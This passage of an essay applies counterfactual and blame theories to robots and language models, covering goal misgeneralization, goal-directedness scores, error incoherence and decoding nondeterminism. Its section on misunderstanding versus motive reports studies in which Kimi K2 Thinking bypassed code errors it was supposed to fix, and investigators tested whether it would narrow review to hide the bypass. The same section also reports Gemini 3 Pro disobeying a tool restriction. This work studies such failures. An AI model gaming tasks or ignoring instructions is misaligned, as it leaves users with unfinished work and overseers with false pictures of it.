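In a separate test on a small grid, Langosco and colleagues used a calculation from Orseau and colleagues to estimate the probability that a policy was an agent rather than a device. The probability was 0.9999 for a policy that always went to the goal's old position and 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting position changed.

It's less clear that the CoinRun agent could have found the moved coin. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the internal state of such agents doesn't represent the coin. If so, the agent can run and jump well, but it heads for the wrong place and also lacks the ability to find the right one.

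The agent's score alone can be misleading, because the coin is often in its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 per cent. This small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. An agent trained with another method, ACE, got the coin in 65.42 per cent of levels.

More varied training also helps. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which agents could find coins anywhere if the training coins had been spread over the last fifth of the level. So this kind of network can learn to go for the coin, though the original agent may still have been unable to.

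### How much of its ability a model uses

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how far a language model uses its abilities to pursue a goal that someone gives it. Their score is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the result they would expect if the model made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means that the model did no better than chance.

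They estimated R* by testing parts of a task separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest two-block tower it could from a set of three, four or five blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement contained a random error. In a subtask, it only had to estimate the height of one block. A simulation then added the errors from this subtask to the true heights of the blocks in the tower task and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of the resulting towers was the estimate of R*.

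The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025, running each one 30 times for each combination of task and number of blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but did not take them. Most models scored below 1. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still much worse than its measuring ability allowed.

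We can apply the formula to the fork, where a random choice delivers 7.5 parcels on average. Suppose C and D can both report how many parcels each corridor holds. D reports 5 and 10, so R* is 10 and its score is (5 − 7.5)/(10 − 7.5) = −1. C reports 5 and 0, so the simulation sends it left, R* is 5, and its score is (5 − 7.5)/(5 − 7.5) = 1. Although both robots deliver five parcels, the score separates C's error from D's different goal. This works only if we treat C's false map as a limit on its ability. If we calculated R* with a correct map instead, it would be 10 for C as well, and C would also score −1.

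Everitt and colleagues call a negative score "anti-goal-directedness", but D is saving its battery, not trying to avoid deliveries. They acknowledge that they measure only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, and that training may have given models other goals, such as keeping their answers short. A model that takes too few measurements may therefore be weakly pursuing the stated goal, or it may be succeeding at keeping its answer short.

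A low score can also come from an inability that the subtasks miss. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested models that, like B, had the right information but could not act on it. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap), their average mismatch with a probability distribution was 0.03 when they listed examples or stated the probabilities. When they had to produce one example at a time, the average was at least 0.43, even after prompts that named the bias or demonstrated the task.

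In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids towards a goal square. It made more wrong moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Mirroring or rotating a grid, which leaves the difficulty unchanged, made no significant difference. When a key opened a door on the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs.

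The model had just managed a harder version of the task, so inability doesn't explain these detours. It might have been attracted to keys, or it might have wrongly believed that it needed one, because the prompt explained what keys were for. To separate these explanations, we would have to know what the model believed about the grid. Arghal and colleagues took a step toward this by decoding a rough map from the model's internal activity, and the model's moves broadly fitted this map.

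### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

The robots make the same move every morning, but a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this variation to study whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They generally ran each model at least 30 times per question and split its error into two parts:

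error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how widely its answers spread around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the model's error that comes from variance. It runs from 0 for completely consistent errors to 1 for completely inconsistent ones.

For example, suppose the first of four corridors is the richest. One robot always takes the second, and another takes the second, third and fourth equally often. If we write each choice as a 1 for the chosen corridor and a 0 for each of the others, and measure error by squared distance, both robots have an error of 2. All of the first robot's error is bias, so its incoherence is 0. The second robot has a squared bias of 4/3 and a variance of 2/3, so its incoherence is 1/3.

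Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science, general knowledge, programming and safety questions. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even on a single question, the longer half of a model's attempts was more incoherent than the shorter half, with similar accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their incoherence stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues predict that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will often look more like industrial accidents than like pursuit of a stable goal.

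Hägele and colleagues describe failures that consist mostly of bias as "consistent pursuit of the wrong objective". This doesn't follow for a program that never varies, because all of its error is bias whatever the cause. B, C, D and E all have an incoherence of 0 at the fork, although each goes left for a different reason. Hägele and colleagues also divide bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and the gap between that objective and what people intended. This division doesn't distinguish a false belief from a different goal, because either can make a model depart from its training objective.

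Language models also make consistent errors that serve no apparent goal. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a model that explained a short piece of code for generating random numbers. Its steps were correct and implied that the output ran from *min* to *max* + *min*, but about 87 per cent of the time it concluded that the output lay between *min* and *max*.

Variance in behavior doesn't rule out a goal either. If D had a faulty wear sensor, it would go right on some mornings even though its goal was always to save its battery.

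### What "never" means for a language model

How much a language model's output varies depends partly on how the software picks each word fragment, or token. With sampling, the software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours likely tokens. At temperature zero, it normally uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes that this should, in theory, make the output deterministic. With a fixed seed, the software still samples but repeats the same series of draws.

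Suppose a model controls a robot at the fork and gives "left" a probability of 51 per cent and "right" 49 per cent. With greedy decoding, the robot always goes left, so three hundred runs give no more information than one. With ordinary sampling, it goes right about half the time. If the sampling seed is fixed, it turns the same way every time, but another seed might send it the other way. Whether the robot ever goes right can therefore depend on the decoding settings, even though the model's probabilities are the same.

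If an output never appears in a sample, we can only put an upper limit on how common it is. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) looked for stories and solutions in which a problem goes away without a cause, for example through divine intervention. Three models produced none in 300 responses, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0 to 1.2 per cent. A model that did this in one response in a hundred on average would still have about a 5 per cent chance of producing none in 300. When explicitly asked for such endings, the models supplied them in 80 to 87 per cent of runs. So they were able to write these endings, and may have produced none earlier only because the task didn't require them.

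*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) counts a question as solvable for a model if more than half of the model's sampled answers are correct. By this standard, in 3.4 per cent of cases Qwen3-32B refused a question it could solve, and in 20 per cent it answered one it couldn't. A different threshold would change which refusals count as failures to use an ability.

Even greedy decoding doesn't always give the same output. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-8B received one prompt alone and then in batches, where several requests are processed together. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the answer diverged from the answer to the single prompt at the 58th token, but in batches of 32 and 128 it matched.

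The cause is rounding, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. Computers round when they add decimal numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the sum. The order depends on the batch size, and a tiny change can reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal scores. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such effects matter for tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 and are negligible near 0 or 1.

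*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested greedy decoding with 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. One model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9 per cent across these combinations with 16-bit numbers, and almost none with 32-bit numbers. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that special software can make outputs identical across batches, though this has drawbacks.

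This variation doesn't require chance. The system is still a deterministic program if we count the rest of the batch and the hardware as part of what determines its output. But a user sees only her own prompt, so she may find that the model never gives a certain answer to it, and then get that answer one day because other people's requests arrived at the same moment.

### Misunderstanding or motive

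*If we had a misalignment warning shot* draws a distinction for language models that resembles the one between C and D. A harmful action is a mistake if the system did not realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent and acted anyway. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) similarly counts an unsuccessful action as aligned if it was a genuine attempt to do what the user wanted, so applying this criterion requires finding out whether the attempt was genuine.

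One test is to make the instructions clearer. In a case from *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only a certain tool, but disobeyed when the tool stopped working. It stopped doing this once the instructions covered what to do if the tool failed. This suggests that the model had misunderstood, but it isn't conclusive, because clearer instructions might also change the behaviour of a model that had understood the original ones and given them little weight.

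Another case in the same essay uses more specific tests. Kimi K2 Thinking had to make a small addition to some software, but existing errors in the code blocked it from saving the work. It was supposed to fix them all, and in 13 per cent of runs it found a way round them instead. The investigators considered whether it was avoiding effort or had misunderstood the task, and checked what each explanation predicted:

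- If it was avoiding effort, it should use the workaround less often when there were fewer errors to fix. It did.
- If it thought the errors should stay, it should sometimes say so when asked about the situation in the third person. It never did.

The first test is much like making the left route more wearing for D. The second test checks the model's understanding without giving it a new instruction, so it avoids the problem with the clearer instructions for Gemini. Together, the two tests are evidence that the model really does tend to avoid work.

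They don't show that Kimi knew the developer would disapprove. The investigators reasoned that Kimi might try to hide the workaround if it knew, so they let it choose how broadly someone would review its work. It didn't choose a narrow review more often after cheating. But it might have found the choice confusing, or it might have known the developer would disapprove and not cared about hiding the workaround. *Model Incrimination*, a research paper that includes this case, says that such confounds limit confidence in its conclusions.

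Inability, error and a different standard can also occur together. *DistressBench* (2026) tests how models respond to people in crisis, and observes that "omission and inability yield identical output". Its researchers therefore questioned 22 models about what their replies had left out. Only 4.1 per cent of the lost marks came from cases in which a model couldn't recognise a satisfactory reply even when shown the criterion. But when the researchers gave models their own accounts of what was missing, the new replies met the criterion only 53.2 per cent of the time. Models also defended the omission in 39.4 per cent of cases about practical resources, but in only 5.3 per cent of cases about compassion.

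*Why Did My Model Do That?*, by Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, studied an action with several motives. Kimi K2.5 was asked to improve an email to investors and found a legal review showing that the company's main client used its product to monitor ethnic minorities in Myanmar. The model disclosed such concerns in the email in 65 per cent of runs, but never did so when the content of the legal review was harmless. Removing only the ethical content reduced the rate to 35 per cent, and removing several possible motives together reduced it to about 3 per cent.

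As with the robot that has two faults, removing some causes had no visible effect while others remained. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first, but it clearly lowered the rate once several other motives were gone. The model's explanations were a poor guide to which motive mattered most, because the one with the largest effect wasn't the one it mentioned most often.

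Singh and colleagues also warn that it can be hard to tell what an edit to a prompt has changed. For example, removing the ethical content from a legal review may also make the company look like a safer investment. An engineer who corrects C's map, by contrast, knows which entry she altered.

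## Blame for an action never taken

An engineer who has traced a late delivery to a wrong entry on C's map knows what to repair, but her manager may still ask how much to blame C for turning left and how much to blame the people who made the map. Under McCarthy and Hayes's simple test for causes, an automaton caused a condition if changing its output would have prevented it. C's left turn passes this test, because ten parcels would have arrived if the motors had received "right".

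The test fails when more agents contribute to an outcome than were needed to produce it. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, no voter could have changed the result alone, so by this test nobody's vote caused the victory.

### Eleven votes to none

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) define an agent's degree of responsibility as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the agent's act made the difference. In the 11–0 vote, five other people have to switch sides to make the count 6–5, where one more switch changes the winner. So *k* is 5 and each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, *k* is 0 and each of the six winning voters has a responsibility of 1, so the degrees don't add up to a fixed total.

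C's responsibility for the missing ten parcels is 1, because changing its move alone would have changed the outcome. A went left, but the right corridor was also too narrow. If we first widen the right corridor in the model, A's move makes the difference, so *k* is 1 and A's responsibility is 1/2. That seems wrong, because no move open to A would have delivered the parcels.

Chockler and Halpern also consider a version in which the modeller decides which changes are allowable. If widening the corridor is not allowable, A's responsibility falls to 0. In their example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. Suzy's responsibility is 1 if the modeller allows the case in which she doesn't throw and Billy misses. If the modeller rules out that case because Billy never misses, her responsibility is 1/2.

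Responsibility in this sense assumes that all the facts are known. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the agent's expected responsibility across the situations the agent considered possible before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that only one rifle holds a live bullet but not which one. The marksman with the bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each thinks the bullet is equally likely to be in any rifle, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

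Suppose C's map gave a 30 per cent chance of ten parcels on the right and a 70 per cent chance of none. C's responsibility would be 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second, so its blame would be 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. C's actual map rules out parcels on the right, so its blame is 0 even though its responsibility is 1.

Blame depends on whose beliefs we use. A doctor may prescribe a drug without knowing that it can kill people with high blood pressure. Her blame for a patient's death is 0 relative to what she believed. A lawyer will reply that the medical literature describes the danger and that she should have checked. Her blame is high relative to what she would have believed if she had. Similarly, C's blame is 1 relative to a correct map. But the doctor could have read the literature, while C had no way to check its map, so saying that C should have known sounds more like a complaint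 about whoever loads the maps.

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and the merits of alternative actions out of their definition of blame. They say that President Truman was, by this definition, partly to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But to decide whether he acted wrongly, we would also have to consider what else he could have done and what would have happened as a result.

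### What it would have cost to go right

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, bring in those alternatives. They compare the agent's action *a* with each other action *a*′ that it could have performed. The first step is to calculate how much less likely *a*′ would have made the bad outcome:

δ = max(0, P(outcome if *a*) − P(outcome if *a*′)).

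They then reduce this figure if *a*′ would have cost the agent more. With c for the cost of an action and N for a number larger than any of the costs, the blameworthiness of *a* relative to *a*′ is

δ × (N − max(c(*a*′) − c(*a*), 0)) / N.

The agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value that any alternative gives. The discount accounts for cases like that of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. We don't usually blame Bob for Tom's death, even though Tom was certain to die once Bob did nothing. A larger N gives such costs less weight.

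Suppose C is carrying an urgent parcel, which will be late with probability 0.9 if it goes left and 0.2 if it goes right. Going right uses 2 more units of battery, and N is 10. Then δ is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The discount multiplies this by (10 − 2)/10 = 0.8, so C's blameworthiness is 0.56. The table shows how this result changes when we alter one part of the model at a time.

| Model | δ | Share left after the discount | Blameworthiness |
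|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| N is 100 | 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.686 |
| N is 2.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| The menu also includes a service lift (late with probability 0.1, extra cost 1) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| The probabilities come from a map on which going right makes the parcel certain to be late | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| "Right" is off the menu | No alternative | No alternative | 0 |

The formula takes the highest value, so adding an option can raise an agent's blameworthiness but never lower it, as long as N stays the same. A modeller who thinks of the service lift will therefore find C more blameworthy than one who doesn't, even though C's behaviour is the same in both models.

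A better alternative counts toward blame for an outcome only if it would have affected that outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine someone who doesn't pull a lever, and six people die. If the agent had pulled it, five would have died anyway, and the sixth person's chance of dying would have fallen to 0.2. The agent's blameworthiness is 0 for the five deaths and, if pulling the lever would have been no burden, 0.8 for the sixth. For the same reason, their formula conflicts with Frankfurt's view of Jones. If Jones was certain that Black would otherwise have made him do the same thing, his blameworthiness for the result is 0, although he intended that result.

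Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say in a footnote that they ignore determinism and assume that agents always have choices. In their models, outside circumstances fix the agent's action, much as C's code, stored state and input fix its output. The modeller separately lists the possible actions. They acknowledge that, on their definition, nobody intends an action that was the only one possible, so an epileptic doesn't intend a seizure. Whether a person with a gun to his head intends to obey depends on whether the modeller lists refusing and dying as a possible action.

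So the sceptic who says that C could only have gone left can accept the whole definition. He will write a menu whose only entry is "left" and get 0.

### No time to abort

In *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals* (2026), Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield offer a rule for deciding which actions count as available alternatives. They point out that a causal model lets us set any variable to any value, including values the agent had no way to bring about. They call this the intervention–feasibility gap.

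Their example is a person who supervises an automated system. She aborts the process if an alarm sounds and she has enough time to respond, and a bad outcome occurs if she doesn't abort. Write A for the alarm, T for enough time, H for the abort and B for the bad outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- H = 1 if A = 1 and T = 1, otherwise 0
- B = 1 if H = 0, otherwise 0

One day the alarm sounds but the response window is too short, so A is 1 and T is 0. H is therefore 0 and B is 1. Applying do(H = 1) changes B to 0, but it also deletes the equation that made the supervisor's abort depend on having enough time, so the result doesn't show that she could have prevented the outcome. Chakraborty and colleagues would direct an inquiry to whatever made T 0, such as the speed of the automation, a slow interface or the lack of an earlier warning.

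They therefore add a second layer to the causal model. It lists the variables that each agent controls and how much time, money or other resources each action uses. Each action also has a gate, a rule that determines whether the action is available to the agent. The gate can depend on the circumstances, what the agent can observe, what resources remain, what agents have already done, and any permissions or contracts. An agent could have prevented an outcome only if some series of its own actions passes every gate, stays within its resources and leads to a different result.

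For example, suppose that five people can approve a pause, that the system stops only if three of them do, and that nobody approves while an attacker is exploiting the system. In the ordinary causal model, setting either "paused" or "enough approvals" to 1 prevents the loss, but no signer controls either variable. Each signer can add only one of the three required approvals, so none could have prevented the loss alone. Any three could have prevented it together while the approval window was open, if each had the resources to approve, but no group could have done so after the window closed.

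Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each of the five signers a responsibility of 1/3, because two others have to approve before her approval makes the difference. A signer can truthfully say that she couldn't have prevented the loss alone and still have had a part in a failure that the group could have avoided. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe the same problem among fishermen who exhaust a fishery. Each fisherman has little blameworthiness if he is justifiably sure that the others will overfish, but the group's blameworthiness is close to 1.

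Liu and Belle (2025), in *What Is a Counterfactual Cause in Action Theories?*, build feasibility into the description of actions by stating the conditions under which each action is possible. When they ask what would have happened without an action, they also remove any later actions it made possible. For example, a robot that never picked up a cup can't have dropped it. They criticize Halpern and Pearl's approach for leaving such matters to the modeller, but someone must write the conditions in Liu and Belle's approach too.

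The gates check actions one at a time, and the definition doesn't require the agent to know which series of actions will work. So, as with output replacement, a stranger at a locked safe wrongly counts as able to open it, unless the modeller adds a gate that lets through only people who know the combination.

### Whether the gates settle anything about determinism

Chakraborty and colleagues assume that the underlying causal model is deterministic. In the pause example, circumstances outside the model fix every approval at 0, so the signers were never going to approve, but their gates are still open. By this standard, C could have delivered ten parcels if the corridor was open, the robot had permission to use it and the battery held enough charge, even though C's program was always going to return "left".

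The definition doesn't require this result, however. A gate may depend on any of the circumstances, including the ones that fix what the agent does. A sceptic could write a gate for each robot that opens only for the move its code returns, and then C could only have gone left. So the gates determine whether an action was feasible only once we have decided which obstacles count. Our reason for counting a short response window but not the agent's own program has to come from the purpose we want blame to serve, not from the gates.

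### What blame is for

One purpose of blame is to give wrongdoers what they deserve. Hard determinists believe that determinism is true and that nobody can deserve blame if it is. They would say this of both a person and C, even if the corridor were open, because neither the person nor the robot could have acted differently with exactly the same past. A hard determinist can still criticise people to improve their conduct or repair a relationship.

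Someone who thinks people deserve blame may still doubt that robots can deserve it. McCarthy thought that the basic notion of free will is the same for people and robots, but that praise and blame need further structure, such as a distinction between good and bad outcomes. He wasn't sure whether all praise or blame for robots is artificial. He also noted that an old legal test for insanity, which excuses people who can't understand the nature and consequences of their acts, is essentially his own test for free will. E fails this test because it computes no consequences. C computes them but gets them wrong, which is closer to ignorance than to insanity.

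Asking what a program could have done can also help correct it, whether or not it deserves blame. McCarthy and Hayes wanted their program to consider "had I done thus-and-so" so that it could improve its procedures. Pilots do something similar. Slides from MPI-SWS, the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, describe research on pilots' reports of near misses, which contained statements about how a flight could have gone better, followed by plans. In the slides' example, a pilot notes that he wouldn't have begun a landing if he had understood the controller, and decides to repeat spoken instructions back from then on.

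This purpose gives a reason to leave the program out of the gates. We want to know which action a *changed* procedure should produce, so we shouldn't rule out every action that the present procedure doesn't produce. We should still rule out actions that no change of procedure would make successful, such as A's trip down the narrow corridor. Blaming the robot is pointless if blame can't correct its behavior. McCarthy suggests that one might praise a robot to get it to do more of the same, but this works only if the robot has something that responds to praise. C doesn't respond to blame, so it would go left again even if we scolded it.

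A third reason to assign blame is to find out who should have acted differently before the robot reached the fork. We can apply Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula to these people. Suppose B is carrying the urgent parcel, with the same probabilities as before. If B's menu is its own list of moves, its blameworthiness is 0. But the programmer could have added "right" to the list. If that would have taken her 0.1 units of effort, her blameworthiness is 0.7 × 0.99, or about 0.69. Deleting a robot's moves therefore removes the robot's blame but not the programmer's.

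For C, we can ask the same about the person who maintains the map. If checking the entry would have cost 5 units, that person's blameworthiness is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. For D, we would look at whoever chose battery wear as the goal, and for E, at whoever wrote "return left".

### A reasonable alternative design

American product liability law has a test of this kind. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (American Law Institute, 1998) treats a product as defective in design if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks, and if omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. The test compares two designs that the manufacturer could have chosen. It doesn't require that the product itself could have done otherwise, so the sceptic's argument about the robot is irrelevant here.

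Late parcels wouldn't normally lead to such a claim, which concerns injury to people or damage to property. But suppose B injures someone in the left corridor because it has no way to turn right. The injured person's lawyer could argue that adding one entry to the robot's list would have prevented the accident at almost no cost. The manufacturer could answer that the extra move would have created other dangers. Courts consider costs much as the blameworthiness formula does, though they don't multiply probabilities by a discount.

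The *Restatement* has a separate rule for manufacturing defects, where a product departs from its intended design. That rule would apply if C's map was correct in the design but one faulty chip corrupted it. Under European Union law, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. An alternative design isn't part of that definition.

Courts also divide liability differently from how Chockler and Halpern divide responsibility. Suppose Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Chockler and Halpern give each thrower a responsibility of 1/2, but they note that under a standard principle of American tort law, the owner could recover the whole $100 from Suzy if Billy had no money.

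### How people blame machines for doing nothing

People seem to consider alternatives when they assign blame. According to the slides from MPI-SWS, people hold a doctor more responsible for a harmful prescription if a better treatment was available.

*Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) tested how people judge a machine's inaction. Participants read about a runaway train in a mine. A repairman or a repair robot could let four miners die or divert the train and kill one. Participants expected the robot more strongly than the human to divert the train, and they blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing. They blamed the human more for diverting the train than for doing nothing.

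A follow-up by Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2016), *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, found the same difference when participants saw a picture of a mechanical-looking robot, but not when they saw a humanoid one. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) compared American and Japanese participants in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* and found similar patterns of blame in both countries.

The cost discount may explain part of this. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count emotional upheaval as a cost, and killing one person to save four would presumably be harder for a man than for a machine. If the cost of acting were 4 on a scale of 10 for the repairman and 0 for the robot, the blameworthiness of doing nothing would be 0.6 for him and 1 for the robot. But people may credit a humanoid robot with feelings, which would bring the two figures closer. The discount doesn't explain why participants blamed the man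 more for acting than for not acting.

The stories in these dilemmas gave the robot an alternative. Other experiments have tested whether determinism reduces the blame people receive. In *Surveying Freedom* (2005), Nahmias, Morris and colleagues described a supercomputer that uses the laws of nature and the complete state of the world before a man's birth to deduce, correctly, that he will rob a bank. Most participants said that he robbed it of his own free will and was to blame.

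Whether people hold someone responsible in a deterministic universe depends on how they are asked. Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, described a universe in which earlier events completely cause every decision. Most participants who were asked in general terms said that nobody there could be fully morally responsible. But most of those who read about a man in that universe who murders his wife and children said that he was fully morally responsible. Nichols and Knobe suggested that the emotional story distorted people's judgment.

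Participants may also misunderstand determinism. Murray and Nahmias (2014) found in *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions* that people who denied responsibility often took determinism to mean that beliefs and desires have no effect on what people do. That reading would be wrong for C, whose map and goal help produce its left turn, but roughly right for E, which goes left without consulting anything.
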